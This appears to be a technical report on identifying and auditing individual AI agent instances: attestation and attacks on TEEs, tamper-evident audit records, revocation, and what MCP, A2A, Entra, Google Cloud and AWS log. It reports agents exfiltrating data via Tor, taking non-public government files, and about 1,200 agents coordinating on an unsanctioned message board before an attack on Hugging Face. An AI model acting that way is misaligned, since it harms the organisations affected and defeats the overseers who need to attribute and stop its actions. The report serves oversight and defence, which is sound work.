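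A TEE can help with this indirectly, through the harness's log. The measured harness could record everything the model reads and every action it proposes, and sign the record with K. If the code is sound and K stays inside the TEE, the vendor cannot later rewrite the record to blame Alice or a different copy. The vendor could still delete the record, unless the harness regularly sends a hash of it to someone else. This would improve the second measure of attribution, whom the investigator has to trust, more than anything else a TEE offers, because the enterprise would no longer need the vendor to be honest about what the model had read.

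### Attacks on trusted execution environments

All of this assumes that the TEE is secure. Researchers broke several in 2025 and 2026, many of them with a device that sits between a server's memory modules and its main board. Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, described one such device, called Battering RAM, that cost less than 50 euros and worked on an older kind of memory. TEE.fail, announced in October 2025, extended the approach to current servers for under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). It extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and an attacker with such a key can produce valid reports for software that is not running in a TEE at all. There was no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory.

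Both attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone who can watch or redirect memory traffic can learn from the repetitions. In September, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *DDRop*. Their device discards selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. This allowed them to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX.

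AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) also kept to its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

Other attacks use only software and need no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors and could then forge reports for any firmware version. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents another attack that lets a malicious host forge SEV-SNP reports. These attacks are harder to dismiss because SEV-SNP is meant to protect a virtual machine from its host's software.

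A forged report affects attribution in much the same way as a stolen attester key. An attacker can use it to tie their own key to the measurement of a build that was not involved, and the authorization server will issue a token based on that report.

How much physical attacks matter depends on who has physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM covers attacks by rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians, police, and people who tamper with memory modules before delivery. An enterprise wants attestation most when it doubts the vendor. If the vendor owns the servers, it has the access that a physical attack requires. If it rents them from a large cloud provider, a dishonest vendor cannot easily open them, so attestation is stronger evidence.

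An ordinary attestation report does not show who holds the machine. Sakurai proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine sign a certificate for its processor's unique number. A verifier would check that the number in the certificate matches the one in the report, so an attacker could not pass off a processor at home as one in a guarded data centre. Intel has proposed a similar certificate issued by a machine's owner, and AMD can give a cloud provider's machines a signing key that identifies the provider. None of these measures protects against an attack by the organisation's own staff, which Sakurai leaves out of scope.

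### When the cost is justified

Processing time is rarely the obstacle. In Sakurai's tests on TDX, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds, or 36% of the roughly 14 milliseconds needed for ordinary verification. TPMs are slower. Sakurai cites earlier work in which a hardware TPM took about 550 milliseconds to sign a report. If the harness requested a new report for each of the 800 requests in the earlier export example, signing would take over seven minutes in total. Using one report per session, followed by ordinary signatures with K, avoids this delay. Even then, a vendor that starts 500 sessions a minute would need at least five TPMs.

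The larger burden is the work around the hardware. Every release of planner-agent has a new hash, so someone has to review the release and update the reference values before the new copies can get tokens. The vendor would also need 5,000 virtual machines to get separate evidence for each of 5,000 sessions. If sessions share a virtual machine, the log depends on the harness to identify which session sent a request, as with SPIRE, though here a verifier has at least checked which harness is running.

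Keeping keys in hardware is worth doing almost wherever the chip is already there, as on most laptops, because it costs little and rules out anyone using a copy of the key. It does not make the laptop itself trustworthy. McGuinness points out that the platform's signature on a local agent's identity covers only the account and the key, not the integrity of the user's computer.

Reporting which code is running is harder to justify. A company that runs its own agents on its own servers already has their logs and can inspect the machines, so it would gain protection mainly against a compromised host. Reporting the code makes more sense when an outside vendor's agent can move money or read medical records, when the customer would otherwise depend on the vendor's account of an incident, and when someone independent can review the code. For the export at 14:32, naming the instance would have been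 an easier first step. The enterprise does not know whose attestation report to ask for until it knows which copy made the request.

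## What audit, oversight and incident response require

Auditors, operators and incident responders need different things from the log of the 14:32 export. An auditor who reviews the export next spring can wait weeks for the records but has to be able to show that nobody has altered them. An operator who could have stopped it at 14:33 needed an identifier that was available while the agent was still running. A responder who has to contain it that evening must find one instance and the agents connected to it, and cut off only those.

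In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), published two years before McGuinness's drafts, Chan, Kolt and colleagues argued for identifying individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session with Claude 3. They compared AI systems to aircraft, where an investigator may need to know about one particular Boeing 747 or about all of them. They warned that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and that nobody may know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They thought IDs were most worthwhile for systems that can have large effects, for instance by making payments or contacting people.

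### What an audit record has to connect

An auditor needs to determine whether somebody had authorised each action. This requires a record, or several matching records, of the principal, the agent, the authorisation in force and the action. The records must be complete, because a missing entry can hide an action just as a false one can. They must also be tamper-evident, so that any later change can be detected.

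Kasselman and colleagues require tamper-evident logs and list the minimum that each event must record. If the records service had kept such a log, its entry for the incident might have looked like this:

| Required field | In the incident | What the field leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | planner-agent | Which copy, if all copies share the name |
| User or system the agent acts for, if any | alice@enterprise.example | Whether Alice asked for this |
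| Resource or tool | Customer records | How many records the agent received |
| Action requested, and the decision | Read; allowed | What the agent did with the records |
| Time, and a number for matching related entries | 14:32, r-5521 | Whether other services logged the same number |
| Any risk assessment that influenced the decision | None | Whether anyone had checked the agent's software |
| Any revocation or other remedy, and its cause | None until hours later | Whether the remedy reached every service |

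A company could fill in every field and still not be able to tell the copies apart. The list also has no field for which agent started this one, so an auditor could trace the delegation only if the matching number covered the whole task.

### Four kinds of record

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a fuller set of records. Their IETF draft has users, agents and services each record their own part of a task, so that nobody has to rely on a single observer. It defines four types:

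| Record | What it captures | In the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, model responses, approvals and refusals | Alice asks for a summary of customer complaints |
| Authorization transition | Changes in permission, such as a grant, an extra approval, a revocation or an expiry | Alice approves `customers:read` |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits | planner-7f3c lets search-sub-92ae read customer records |
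| Action | What happened at the point where it took effect | search-sub-92ae reads 80,000 records |

Every record carries a `trace_id`, which is the same throughout the task, and a `parent_id`, which points to an earlier event. Adapted from the draft's example, the action record might be:

```
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "trace-abc",
  "parent_id": "del-789",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-09T14:32:00Z",
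  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "search-sub-92ae" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user",
                    "id": "alice@enterprise.example" },
  "action": { "type": "api_call",
              "target": "records.enterprise.example",
              "operation": "read_customers" },
  "delegation_chain": ["alice@enterprise.example",
                       "planner-7f3c", "search-sub-92ae"]
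}
```

An auditor can follow `parent_id` back to the delegation, and from there to what Alice typed. The auditor would then easily see that she asked for a summary of complaints and the agent exported 80,000 records. In the draft's example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent are all involved, and without linked records, the user seeking a refund cannot tell which one was at fault.

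The draft is inconsistent about who writes the action record. Its overview assigns the record to the agent, but its definition places it at the boundary where the action took effect, and the service there can describe the request as it arrived. A record made at the boundary would be better evidence because it doesn't depend on the party under investigation.

The links also break when one step uses an older kind of credential, such as an API key or a cookie. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to the proposal, asked for guidance on delegation chains that include such steps. This gap could be common because so many organisations run agents on shared API keys.

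### Why an agent's own log is not enough

Suppose the enterprise's log records an export request from search-sub-92ae and the vendor's log does not. An outsider has no reason to trust one log over the other. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that an agent that records itself can produce useful telemetry but cannot, by itself, give a third party non-repudiation. Signing the log does not solve the problem if the vendor has the signing key, because the vendor can edit an entry and sign it again.

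Many systems use a hash chain to make such edits visible. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so if someone changes entry 400, it no longer matches the hash in entry 401. This catches somebody who can alter only a single entry. The log's owner can alter entry 400 and recompute every later hash, and the new chain will look valid unless someone outside has kept a copy of one of the replaced hashes.

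A transparency log provides that outside copy. Its operator accepts a signed record, or only a hash of it, adds it to an append-only list and returns a receipt. After that, nobody can plausibly deny that the record existed with that content when the operator received it. Auditors can also check that the operator has shown all of them the same history. If the vendor had registered a record naming search-sub-92ae at 14:33, it could not have replaced that record the next day with one naming planner-2c41. But if it registered records only once a day, it would have up to a day to change them first. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want important records registered before they leave the environment that produced them, or as soon as the network allows.

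A receipt shows that a record existed, but the record may be false. Attestation can add evidence of which software produced the record, and the draft lets companies combine attestation with receipts. Neither shows when a record was never submitted, so auditors would have to find the omission by comparing the agent's records with the service's. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if the service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

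### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

Kühlewind and Birkholz wanted a new IETF working group to turn this architecture into standards. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session to form it, with Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle as fellow proponents. The group would have defined a common format for audit records and a way to pass between services the identifiers that link those records. Its proposed chair was Yaroslav Rosomakho, one of Kasselman's co-authors.

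Kühlewind submitted the request on 22 May and revised it twice within a week. The IETF declined it on 6 July, and the public history gives no reason. Overlap with existing groups may have been one. Thomas Fossati had pointed out a lot of overlap with WIMSE, OAuth and others in May, according to a message in the RATS mailing list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), and the request itself listed six groups with overlapping technology. The IETF was not refusing all agent proposals, since one on agent communication got a two-hour session in Vienna on 23 July, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

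Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised architecture on 7 September. It is still an individual draft, and the field names in its examples are placeholders. A company that wants linked records today therefore has to agree with its vendors on a format.

### Which proofs last as evidence

Companies can meanwhile keep the signatures that agents already make, though some are much better evidence than others a year later.

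In mutual TLS, the client signs only the handshake, and the two sides protect the requests with shared keys. Even if the records service had recorded the whole connection and kept its keys, the vendor could object that the service was able to write the request itself. Anyone who relies on the log entry therefore has to trust the service.

A DPoP proof is easier to recheck because it contains the public key. With the proof, the token and the authorization server's public key, an auditor could confirm that somebody with the agent's key had signed a proof for a read of `/customers`. But the proof omits the query and the body, so the auditor could not tell from the proof whether the agent had asked for ten records or 80,000.

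An HTTP message signature can settle that dispute if it is made with a private key rather than a shared secret and covers the query. If it also covers the body, and the service has kept the body, an auditor can show where the agent's software asked to send an export.

To make any of these signatures recheckable, the service has to keep more than an ordinary log line. It needs the signed parts exactly as they arrived, the signature, the public key and whatever linked that key to the agent. Certificates may last only an hour and issuers replace their signing keys, so an auditor may be unable to obtain them later. If the service logs only "signature valid", the auditor has to trust that the service checked the signature correctly. The service also needs to protect complete proofs while someone could still reuse them.

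### Archived signatures and the December 2026 disclosures

A signature is evidence only as long as nobody else could have made it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They did not name the affected algorithms.

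US agencies had referred to these discoveries three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government systems to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to sign software. The guidance does not say that any of these methods has been broken.

It is therefore unknown whether the disclosures affect ES256, the signature algorithm in the earlier DPoP example. The archived proof contains the public key. If a forger could work out the private key from it, they could sign a new proof dated 14:32 on 9 March, and an innocent agent could be blamed. The vendor could also dismiss a genuine proof as a later forgery, which may be the more common problem in court.

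Moving to post-quantum signatures protects only new entries. For older entries, a company needs evidence that the signature existed before anyone could have forged it. Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, describes one source of such evidence, an independent time stamp authority that signs a hash together with the time it received the hash. A receipt from a transparency log can serve the same purpose. The authority or log may itself use an algorithm vulnerable to quantum attack, so the safest course is to have the archive stamped again with a post-quantum signature. One hash can cover a whole year of entries, so this need not be expensive.

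The new stamp would not remove all doubt about older signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses have always existed, and they are withholding exactly when they found them, so somebody else may have found them earlier. Hash chains are probably safer, because one of NIST's post-quantum standards builds signatures from ordinary hash functions and, according to the statement, those standards are unaffected.

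Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A June 2026 executive order sets a 2031 deadline for digital signatures on the US government's high-value systems. A company that waits until 2031 to restamp its archive might no longer be able to prove that its oldest signatures are genuine.

### Checking each action against a signed message

The signatures above come from the agent's software. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, has the user sign instead. The system is a gateway on a separate machine that the agent cannot control, and it works like this:

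1. Alice's software signs every message she sends to the agent. The signature covers her user name, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time.
2. The gateway checks the signature, refuses a repeated nonce, and by default requires the time to be within 300 seconds of its own. It then marks the message as the session's active one.
3. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway with the identifier of the active message.
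4. The gateway checks whether Alice's role permits that tool, whether the details are acceptable (such as the recipient of a payment), and whether the call is within a rate limit.
5. It allows or refuses the call and adds the decision to a hash chain.

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks adapted from a study of real agents, running each attack five times per model. A model failed if it attempted the dangerous action even once. Among models that completed all eight, the share of attacks refused ranged from 38% to 100%. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models attempted, but Kodathala acknowledges that this follows almost directly from a policy that denies those tools to the attacker's role.

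A comparison on nine cases gives more evidence of the value of identity. The full design blocked all nine. A version that checked the details of each action but not who was asking blocked four, and missed five in which an attacker posed as the owner. A version with only delegation tokens blocked none. Kodathala rebuilt the logic of the rival designs instead of running their software, so the results apply to the components, not the products.

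In the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker. It also refused a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models tested. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, though this seems to exclude the network trip to a gateway on another machine.

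The link between an action and a particular message from Alice is what helps an auditor, and neither DPoP nor SPIFFE provides it. In the incident, this link would have connected the export to a request for a summary of complaints, but it would not have prevented the export if Alice's role allowed it. Nor would it have identified which copy of the agent acted. The agent software logs in with its own token and the gateway records the user and session, so two copies working in one session look the same.

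The signature is also weaker evidence than it appears. It is an HMAC, which is made with a secret that Alice and the gateway share. Kodathala points out that the gateway could therefore have produced it, so an outsider who distrusts the gateway's operator cannot rely on it. Giving each user a private key would fix this, but it would require more key management and make checks slower.

### Stopping an agent while it acts

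Live oversight leaves much less time to act. In the earlier example, the harness needed 800 requests to collect all 80,000 records, which takes 80 seconds at ten requests a second. If an alert reaches the operator after one minute and they take another minute to react, the export finishes 40 seconds before they act.

For fast actions, software has to intervene first. The records service could pause any agent that reads more than 1,000 records and ask a person whether it should continue. To do this, the service needs the instance's name in each request. If requests give only `planner-agent`, the limit applies to thousands of copies together, and ordinary morning traffic could trigger it. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave real-time use of their records out of scope, so their trail would not provide this safeguard even if everyone adopted it.

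An operator must also be able to trace the name to something they can stop. Ending the process prevents new requests but may not cancel an export that the service has already queued. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, recommends a tested procedure that halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels queued actions.

Goli's examples show how much the delay can vary. When an agent misbehaved in a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, and staff contained the incident within an hour. The agent was running in the institute's own test system, so nobody had to find out whose it was. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner in the Hugging Face case. Better credentials would not have helped much if nobody was watching the agents closely enough.

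Kasselman and colleagues point to the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, a standard way for services to notify each other of problems such as a revoked session or a possibly stolen token. A service that receives such a notice must stop relying on the affected tokens and on any decisions it has cached. The notice has to identify the agent instance, or the service will have to cut off every copy of the agent.

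### How long revocation takes

Suppose responders have identified search-sub-92ae and the authorization server now refuses it new tokens. A service that checks tokens by itself, and receives no notice, will go on accepting the current one until it expires. For an agent that sends ten requests a second, the token's lifetime makes a large difference:

| | Ten-minute token | 24-hour token |
|---|---|---|
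| Longest delay | 10 minutes | 24 hours |
| Average delay, if responders act at a random moment | 5 minutes | 12 hours |
| Requests accepted during the average delay | 3,000 | 432,000 |
| Tokens needed per agent per day | 144 | 1 |
| Tokens needed per day for 5,000 agents running constantly | 720,000 | 5,000 |

Kasselman and colleagues describe short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. This is reasonable for ten-minute tokens in most settings, though in the incident 3,000 requests would still have been enough to read all the customer records. With 24-hour tokens, the company needs another way to revoke access. The service can ask the authorization server about every token, which makes revocation almost immediate but adds a query to each request. If the service reuses each answer for a minute, revocation is delayed by at most a minute. The service can also block the instance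 by name or subscribe to notices.

Slow detection can make all these delays unimportant. In one of Goli's cases, an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and the agency responsible for the portal did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later. An agent running for that long on ten-minute tokens would renew them 12,096 times, because nobody would have told the authorization server to stop issuing them.

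### Finding the parent and siblings

If the trouble began with planner-7f3c, responders have to suspend it and all its helpers, including search-sub-92ae. The delegation chain in the token names the planner, but the other helpers are harder for the enterprise to find. Its records service has logs only for the helpers that called it, and another may have been sending email through a different service. The authorization server can list the helpers that obtained tokens through it, and the vendor's platform should have a record of every agent it started. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest a standard way to search audit records by agent, session, user, tool or time, which would help if the vendor let its customers search its records.

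If planner-7f3c had four other helpers, responders would suspend six agents in total. Revoking Alice's approval would stop all the copies working for her, and disabling planner-agent's registration would stop thousands of copies. An enterprise might hesitate to use either of these broader options on weak evidence.

A complete record of which agent created which can still miss agents involved in an incident. Goli cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that influence each other this way need not share a parent, and a delegation chain does not record their messages. To find them, responders need a record of what each agent read.

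### What NIST and EU law ask for

In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked industry how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way, and how to ensure non-repudiation while tying each action to a human authorization. The second question combines two problems that need different evidence, since a signature from an agent's key does not show what Alice approved. The proposed project would first cover agents inside enterprises, where there is more control and visibility, and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

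According to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), the agency has since published a summary of the responses and is still taking comments. It has not yet produced the practical guide the project is meant to deliver.

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

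These articles do not require logs to name the agent instance. The only detailed list of log contents is for remote biometric identification, and it includes the identity of the people who verified a match. A company could probably satisfy the logging rule with entries that name only the product, as long as the entries served the stated purposes. An agent that reads customer records for a sales team would not normally count as high-risk anyway.

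The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company has to check which date applies to its system to know when the logging rules become binding.

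No single mechanism meets the needs of audit, oversight and incident response. In the table, "with" marks a need that a mechanism meets only when combined with something else.

| Mechanism | Links principal, agent, authorization and action | Evidence a third party can recheck | Stops one instance during the action | Finds and revokes its parent and siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | No | No | No | No |
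| Bearer token for each instance | With the platform's records | Only what the issuer signed | With revocation notices or token checks | With the platform's records |
| Mutual TLS | With a token and instance names | No, for the requests | With a certificate for each instance | With the platform's records |
| DPoP | With instance claims | Method and address only, with archived keys | With instance claims or a list of keys | With delegation chains |
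| HTTP message signatures | With instance claims | Yes, including the content, with archived keys and timestamps | With instance claims or a list of keys | With delegation chains |
| SPIFFE workload identity | With a token and a name for each instance | With signed requests | With a name for each instance | With the platform's records |
| Agent-instance claims and delegation chains | With the service's log | With message signatures | With revocation notices or a block at the service | With the authorization server's or platform's records |
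| Hardware attestation | No | Yes, for the software loaded | No | No |
| Transparency log | With linked audit records | Yes, for when a record existed | No | No |
| Signed user messages (aiAuthZ) | With instance claims | With private keys for users | With instance claims | With delegation chains |

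## What agent protocols and cloud platforms record today

Suppose two copies of planner-agent are working for Alice in separate sessions at 14:32, and one deletes a forecast from the company's shared drive. Alice wants to stop that session and keep the other. Both copies have the same user, product and registration, so she can tell them apart in a log only if it contains information about the session, the process or the credential. For each protocol and platform, the question is whether someone reading the service's log could tell the two copies apart, and whose claim they would have to trust to do so.

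### The Model Context Protocol

An agent that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) sends its requests to a tool server, which might then delete a file. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current specification, makes authorization optional. If a server uses HTTP and supports authorization, the client must send an access token after the word `Bearer` with every request. The specification builds on the bearer-token standard, and its list of standards does not include DPoP, mutual TLS or SPIFFE.

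The client must request a token for one particular tool server, and that server must refuse tokens meant for any other. The server also must not pass the client's token on to another service. This rule stops tool servers from spreading working copies of an agent's token, but it can make the last log in the chain less informative. If the tool server deletes the forecast with its own account, the shared drive's log names the tool server, and investigators have to check the tool server's log to find out which agent was behind the deletion.

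The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes it harder to tell copies apart in two ways, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The revision removed protocol sessions and the `Mcp-Session-Id` header. Previously, a server that assigned session IDs would normally have given Alice's two copies different ones. The revision also deprecated dynamic client registration, which let each installation register itself and receive its own client identifier. The preferred method now uses a web address as the identifier, and every copy of a product can present the same address.

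Clients should instead describe themselves in the `clientInfo` field of each request. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* gives an example with the name `my-app` and the version `1.0`, which would be the same for both copies. A client can also send a trace number for the task in the `traceparent` field. The two sessions would normally have different trace numbers, so a server that logged them could tell the copies apart. But the client chooses the number, and the protocol does not require it to send one.

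A server can keep state between requests by giving the client a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. If the server logs its handles, investigators may be able to connect the deletion to earlier requests from the same session. But a handle is weak evidence of identity, because any copy that obtains it can presumably use it.

Optional extensions can add other ways to obtain a token. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes the first two. One lets a program get a token when no user is present. The other, which Model Context Protocol (MCP) lists as final, lets a company manage access through its existing identity system. Both mainly concern who may connect, so neither helps much with Alice's two copies. *feat(auth): add unified auth protocol discovery and optional DPoP support* (nypdmax, February 2026) proposed adding DPoP to MCP's Python software. Even if the maintainers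 accepted it, DPoP would be an option in only one library.

Many tool servers run on the same computer as the agent and communicate with it directly instead of over HTTP. Under the Model Context Protocol, these local servers should take credentials from their environment, often an API key that someone has put in a settings file. If both of Alice's sessions start the server with the same settings, the shared drive receives the same key from each.

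Existing login systems can make clients even harder to tell apart. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), a set of engineering notes, explains that Microsoft's identity system, Entra, does not offer dynamic client registration. As a workaround, it suggests a small program that answers every registration request with the same client identifier. Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code would then share one identifier, and the log would not even show which product had deleted the file.

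### The Agent2Agent protocol

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 so that agents could send each other tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, which describes what it can do and how callers should authenticate. In version 0.3, from July 2025, a card can declare an API key, HTTP authentication (such as a password or bearer token), OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect or mutual TLS. The protocol requires none of these, and a card can omit the field that lists them.

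The card identifies the agent that receives the task, so it does not help identify the caller. If Alice's two copies each asked a file-management agent for help, that agent would log two tasks with separate identifiers, and investigators could see which one led to the deletion. To find out which copy sent that task, they would need either credentials that differ between the copies or the vendor's own record of task identifiers.

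### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own kind of entry in a company's Microsoft directory. According to Microsoft's notes, it became generally available on 1 May 2026. Its central objects are the blueprint, a template for one kind of agent, and the agent identity, which has its own permissions and appears in logs. Microsoft keeps the credentials on the blueprint rather than on the agent identity.

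An agent that acts on its own gets a token like this:

1. Its software authenticates as the blueprint. In a field called `fmi_path`, it names the agent identity it wants to use.
2. Entra returns an intermediate token.
3. The software exchanges this for an access token in the agent identity's name.

Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes the blueprint as impersonating the agent identity. Entra can check the blueprint's credential and its relationship to the agent identity, but it cannot verify the software's claim about which of the blueprint's agents is acting. Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* warns that an attacker with a blueprint's credentials can authenticate as any of that blueprint's agent identities. The attacker could then delete the forecast under the name of an uninvolved agent.

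The outcome for Alice's two copies depends on how many agent identities the company creates. Microsoft recommends one per logical agent. In its guide to design patterns, it advises against giving each replica its own identity, saying this would add work "without any audit, access control, or accountability benefit". That is hard to accept here, because separate identities would let Alice stop one copy and keep the other. Microsoft suggests using identifiers in the application itself to tell sessions apart, so investigators would have to rely on the agent's own software.

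Microsoft's use of "instance" could easily mislead an investigator. Its log documentation describes an agent identity as "a specific running instance of an agent", labelled `agenticAppInstance` in the log, and its best-practice guide recommends a unique identity for each agent instance. But under the advice on replicas, fifty running copies can share that identity. Microsoft seems to use "instance" to mean a named deployment, such as one department's audit agent.

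A company can pass the test by creating a temporary agent identity for each session and deleting it afterwards. Microsoft supports this but warns that it adds an unpredictable delay, and that separate identities for every meeting or document are impractical at high volume. Some agents also need a user account, for instance to have a mailbox, and those accounts count towards the directory's size limit. According to Microsoft's notes, the default limit is 300,000 objects for a company with a verified domain, and deleted agent accounts count in full for another 30 days. A vendor that started 500 sessions a minute and gave each its own account would reach the limit in ten hours.

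When the agent acts for Alice, the access token's `appid` or `azp` claim contains the agent identity, and its `oid` claim identifies Alice. An optional claim, `xms_par_app_azp`, identifies the blueprint. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, who decoded real tokens for an agent with a user account, also found the agent identity in `appid`. The sample token that Microsoft publishes has no `cnf` claim, so it appears to be a bearer token. Its issue and expiry times are 29,100 seconds apart, so anyone who copied such a token soon after it was issued could use it for about eight hours.

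### How well Entra's logs worked in tests

On 7 May 2026, Graeber had an agent called Agent001 add a new secret to a blueprint it did not belong to. Three logs recorded parts of what happened:

| Log | What it showed | What it got wrong or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Agent001 added the secret | Marked Agent001 as `notAgentic`, with no blueprint or network address |
| Activity log for Microsoft Graph, the service that received the request | The request, its network address and a number for the token | Whether the caller was an AI agent |
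| Sign-in log | Agent001 was an agent, which blueprint it came from, and the same token number | What the agent did with the token |

An investigator could match the last two logs by the token number. The audit log did not include that number, so Graeber had to match it to the others by the agent's identifier and the time. The request arrived at 17:41:25, and the audit entry followed 59 seconds later. If two copies with the same agent identity had made the same kind of change within that minute, an investigator could not have been sure which request belonged to which entry.

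Graeber described the product as still in preview and suggested that Microsoft might not have finished the missing fields yet. According to Microsoft's notes, however, the product had become generally available six days earlier. Microsoft may have corrected the audit log since then.

The second test, on 8 May, went better. Graeber had Agent001 send an email on a user's behalf, and the Exchange mail log recorded the agent (`AgentId`), its blueprint (`AgentBlueprintId`) and the user (`UserId`). The token and request numbers in the mail log matched those in the activity log. The network address in the mail log belonged to Microsoft, but the activity and sign-in logs both recorded the agent's own address.

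If the planner-agent vendor obtained a separate token for each copy, a log like this would distinguish Alice's two sessions. Microsoft's record would show which token the sender used, but only the vendor could say which copy had received it. If the copies shared a token, their entries would have the same token number.

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent Id* (2026) found that agent activity has the same format as activity by ordinary applications, so companies can search these logs with tools they already have. But investigators have to know which fields mark an agent. Graeber had to infer from two of these fields that Agent001 was acting for a person, because Microsoft does not record this explicitly.

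### Google Cloud agent identity

Google protects its tokens better than Microsoft appears to, but its agent names are no more precise. Google Cloud gives each deployed agent a SPIFFE ID and an X.509 certificate that lasts 24 hours. The ID is based on where the agent is deployed. It contains the company's trust domain, the Google service, the project and the region, and ends with an identifier for the deployment, such as `my-test-agent`.

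If the company deletes the agent and deploys a replacement with the same code and display name, Google gives the replacement a new identifier, so investigators can tell the old agent's actions from the new one's. But two sessions of one deployment share the same SPIFFE ID, so investigators could not use that ID to tell Alice's copies apart in the log.

Google binds an agent's access tokens for Google's own cloud services to the agent's certificate, and agents connect to those services with mutual TLS by default. Agents also use DPoP for requests that go through Google's Agent Gateway to other services. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a thief who tries a bound token from another computer should receive a 401 error with the message "Context-Aware Access requirements are not met". A developer can turn this protection off so that agents can share tokens, though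 Google strongly discourages it. Anyone relying on the protection as evidence should therefore check how the developer had configured the agent.

The protection is also weaker when an agent uses an outside tool that accepts only an API key or password. Google Cloud's auth manager is a vault that stores these credentials and records which agent uses them. But the outside tool receives an ordinary key, so its log would identify the key's owner. To identify the agent, investigators would have to ask the company for Google's record.

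Google Cloud's logs show the identities of both the user and the agent when an agent acts for a user, and only the agent's identity when it acts on its own authority. Google's guides do not name the log field that holds these identities or describe a session identifier in these entries.

A company's own design can remove one of the two names. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, worked through an example in which a Google-hosted agent calls four tool servers:

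| Tool server | Whose authority the agent's request uses |
|---|---|
| Documents | The employee's |
| Email | The employee who approved the message |
| BigQuery, Google's data warehouse | The agent's |
| Ticketing, run by an outside vendor | The employee's |

The design limits the damage from prompt injection because the agent can read only documents that Alice can read, and it never holds a token for sending email. But Stevens has the document server log the employee, so if one of Alice's sessions deleted the forecast there, the entry might look as though Alice had done it. BigQuery's log shows the agent but not the employee. To reconstruct a task that used all four servers, an investigator would need the agent's own log to connect their entries.

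### AWS trusted identity propagation

AWS can record a session if the customer supplies the session's name. Its trusted identity propagation feature passes on the identity of the user behind a request. Steele's demonstration used the enhanced version of this feature to add a coding agent's session to CloudTrail, the AWS activity log.

An entry in that demonstration identifies the caller in three places:

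| Field in CloudTrail | Value | Would it separate two Amp sessions? |
|---|---|---|
| `principalId` | Ends in `aidan@amp` | No |
| `onBehalfOf` | `aidan`, and the server that vouched for this name | No |
| `transactionContext` | The agent, its session, the laptop's serial number and the kind of evidence | Yes |

Alice's two copies would pass the test if each had its own value in `transactionContext`. AWS can confirm that the company's login server supplied the value, but it does not check whether the value is true. A malicious agent could also get around Steele's detection, although Steele encrypted saved credentials together with the result of the agent check so that one session would not simply pick up another's.

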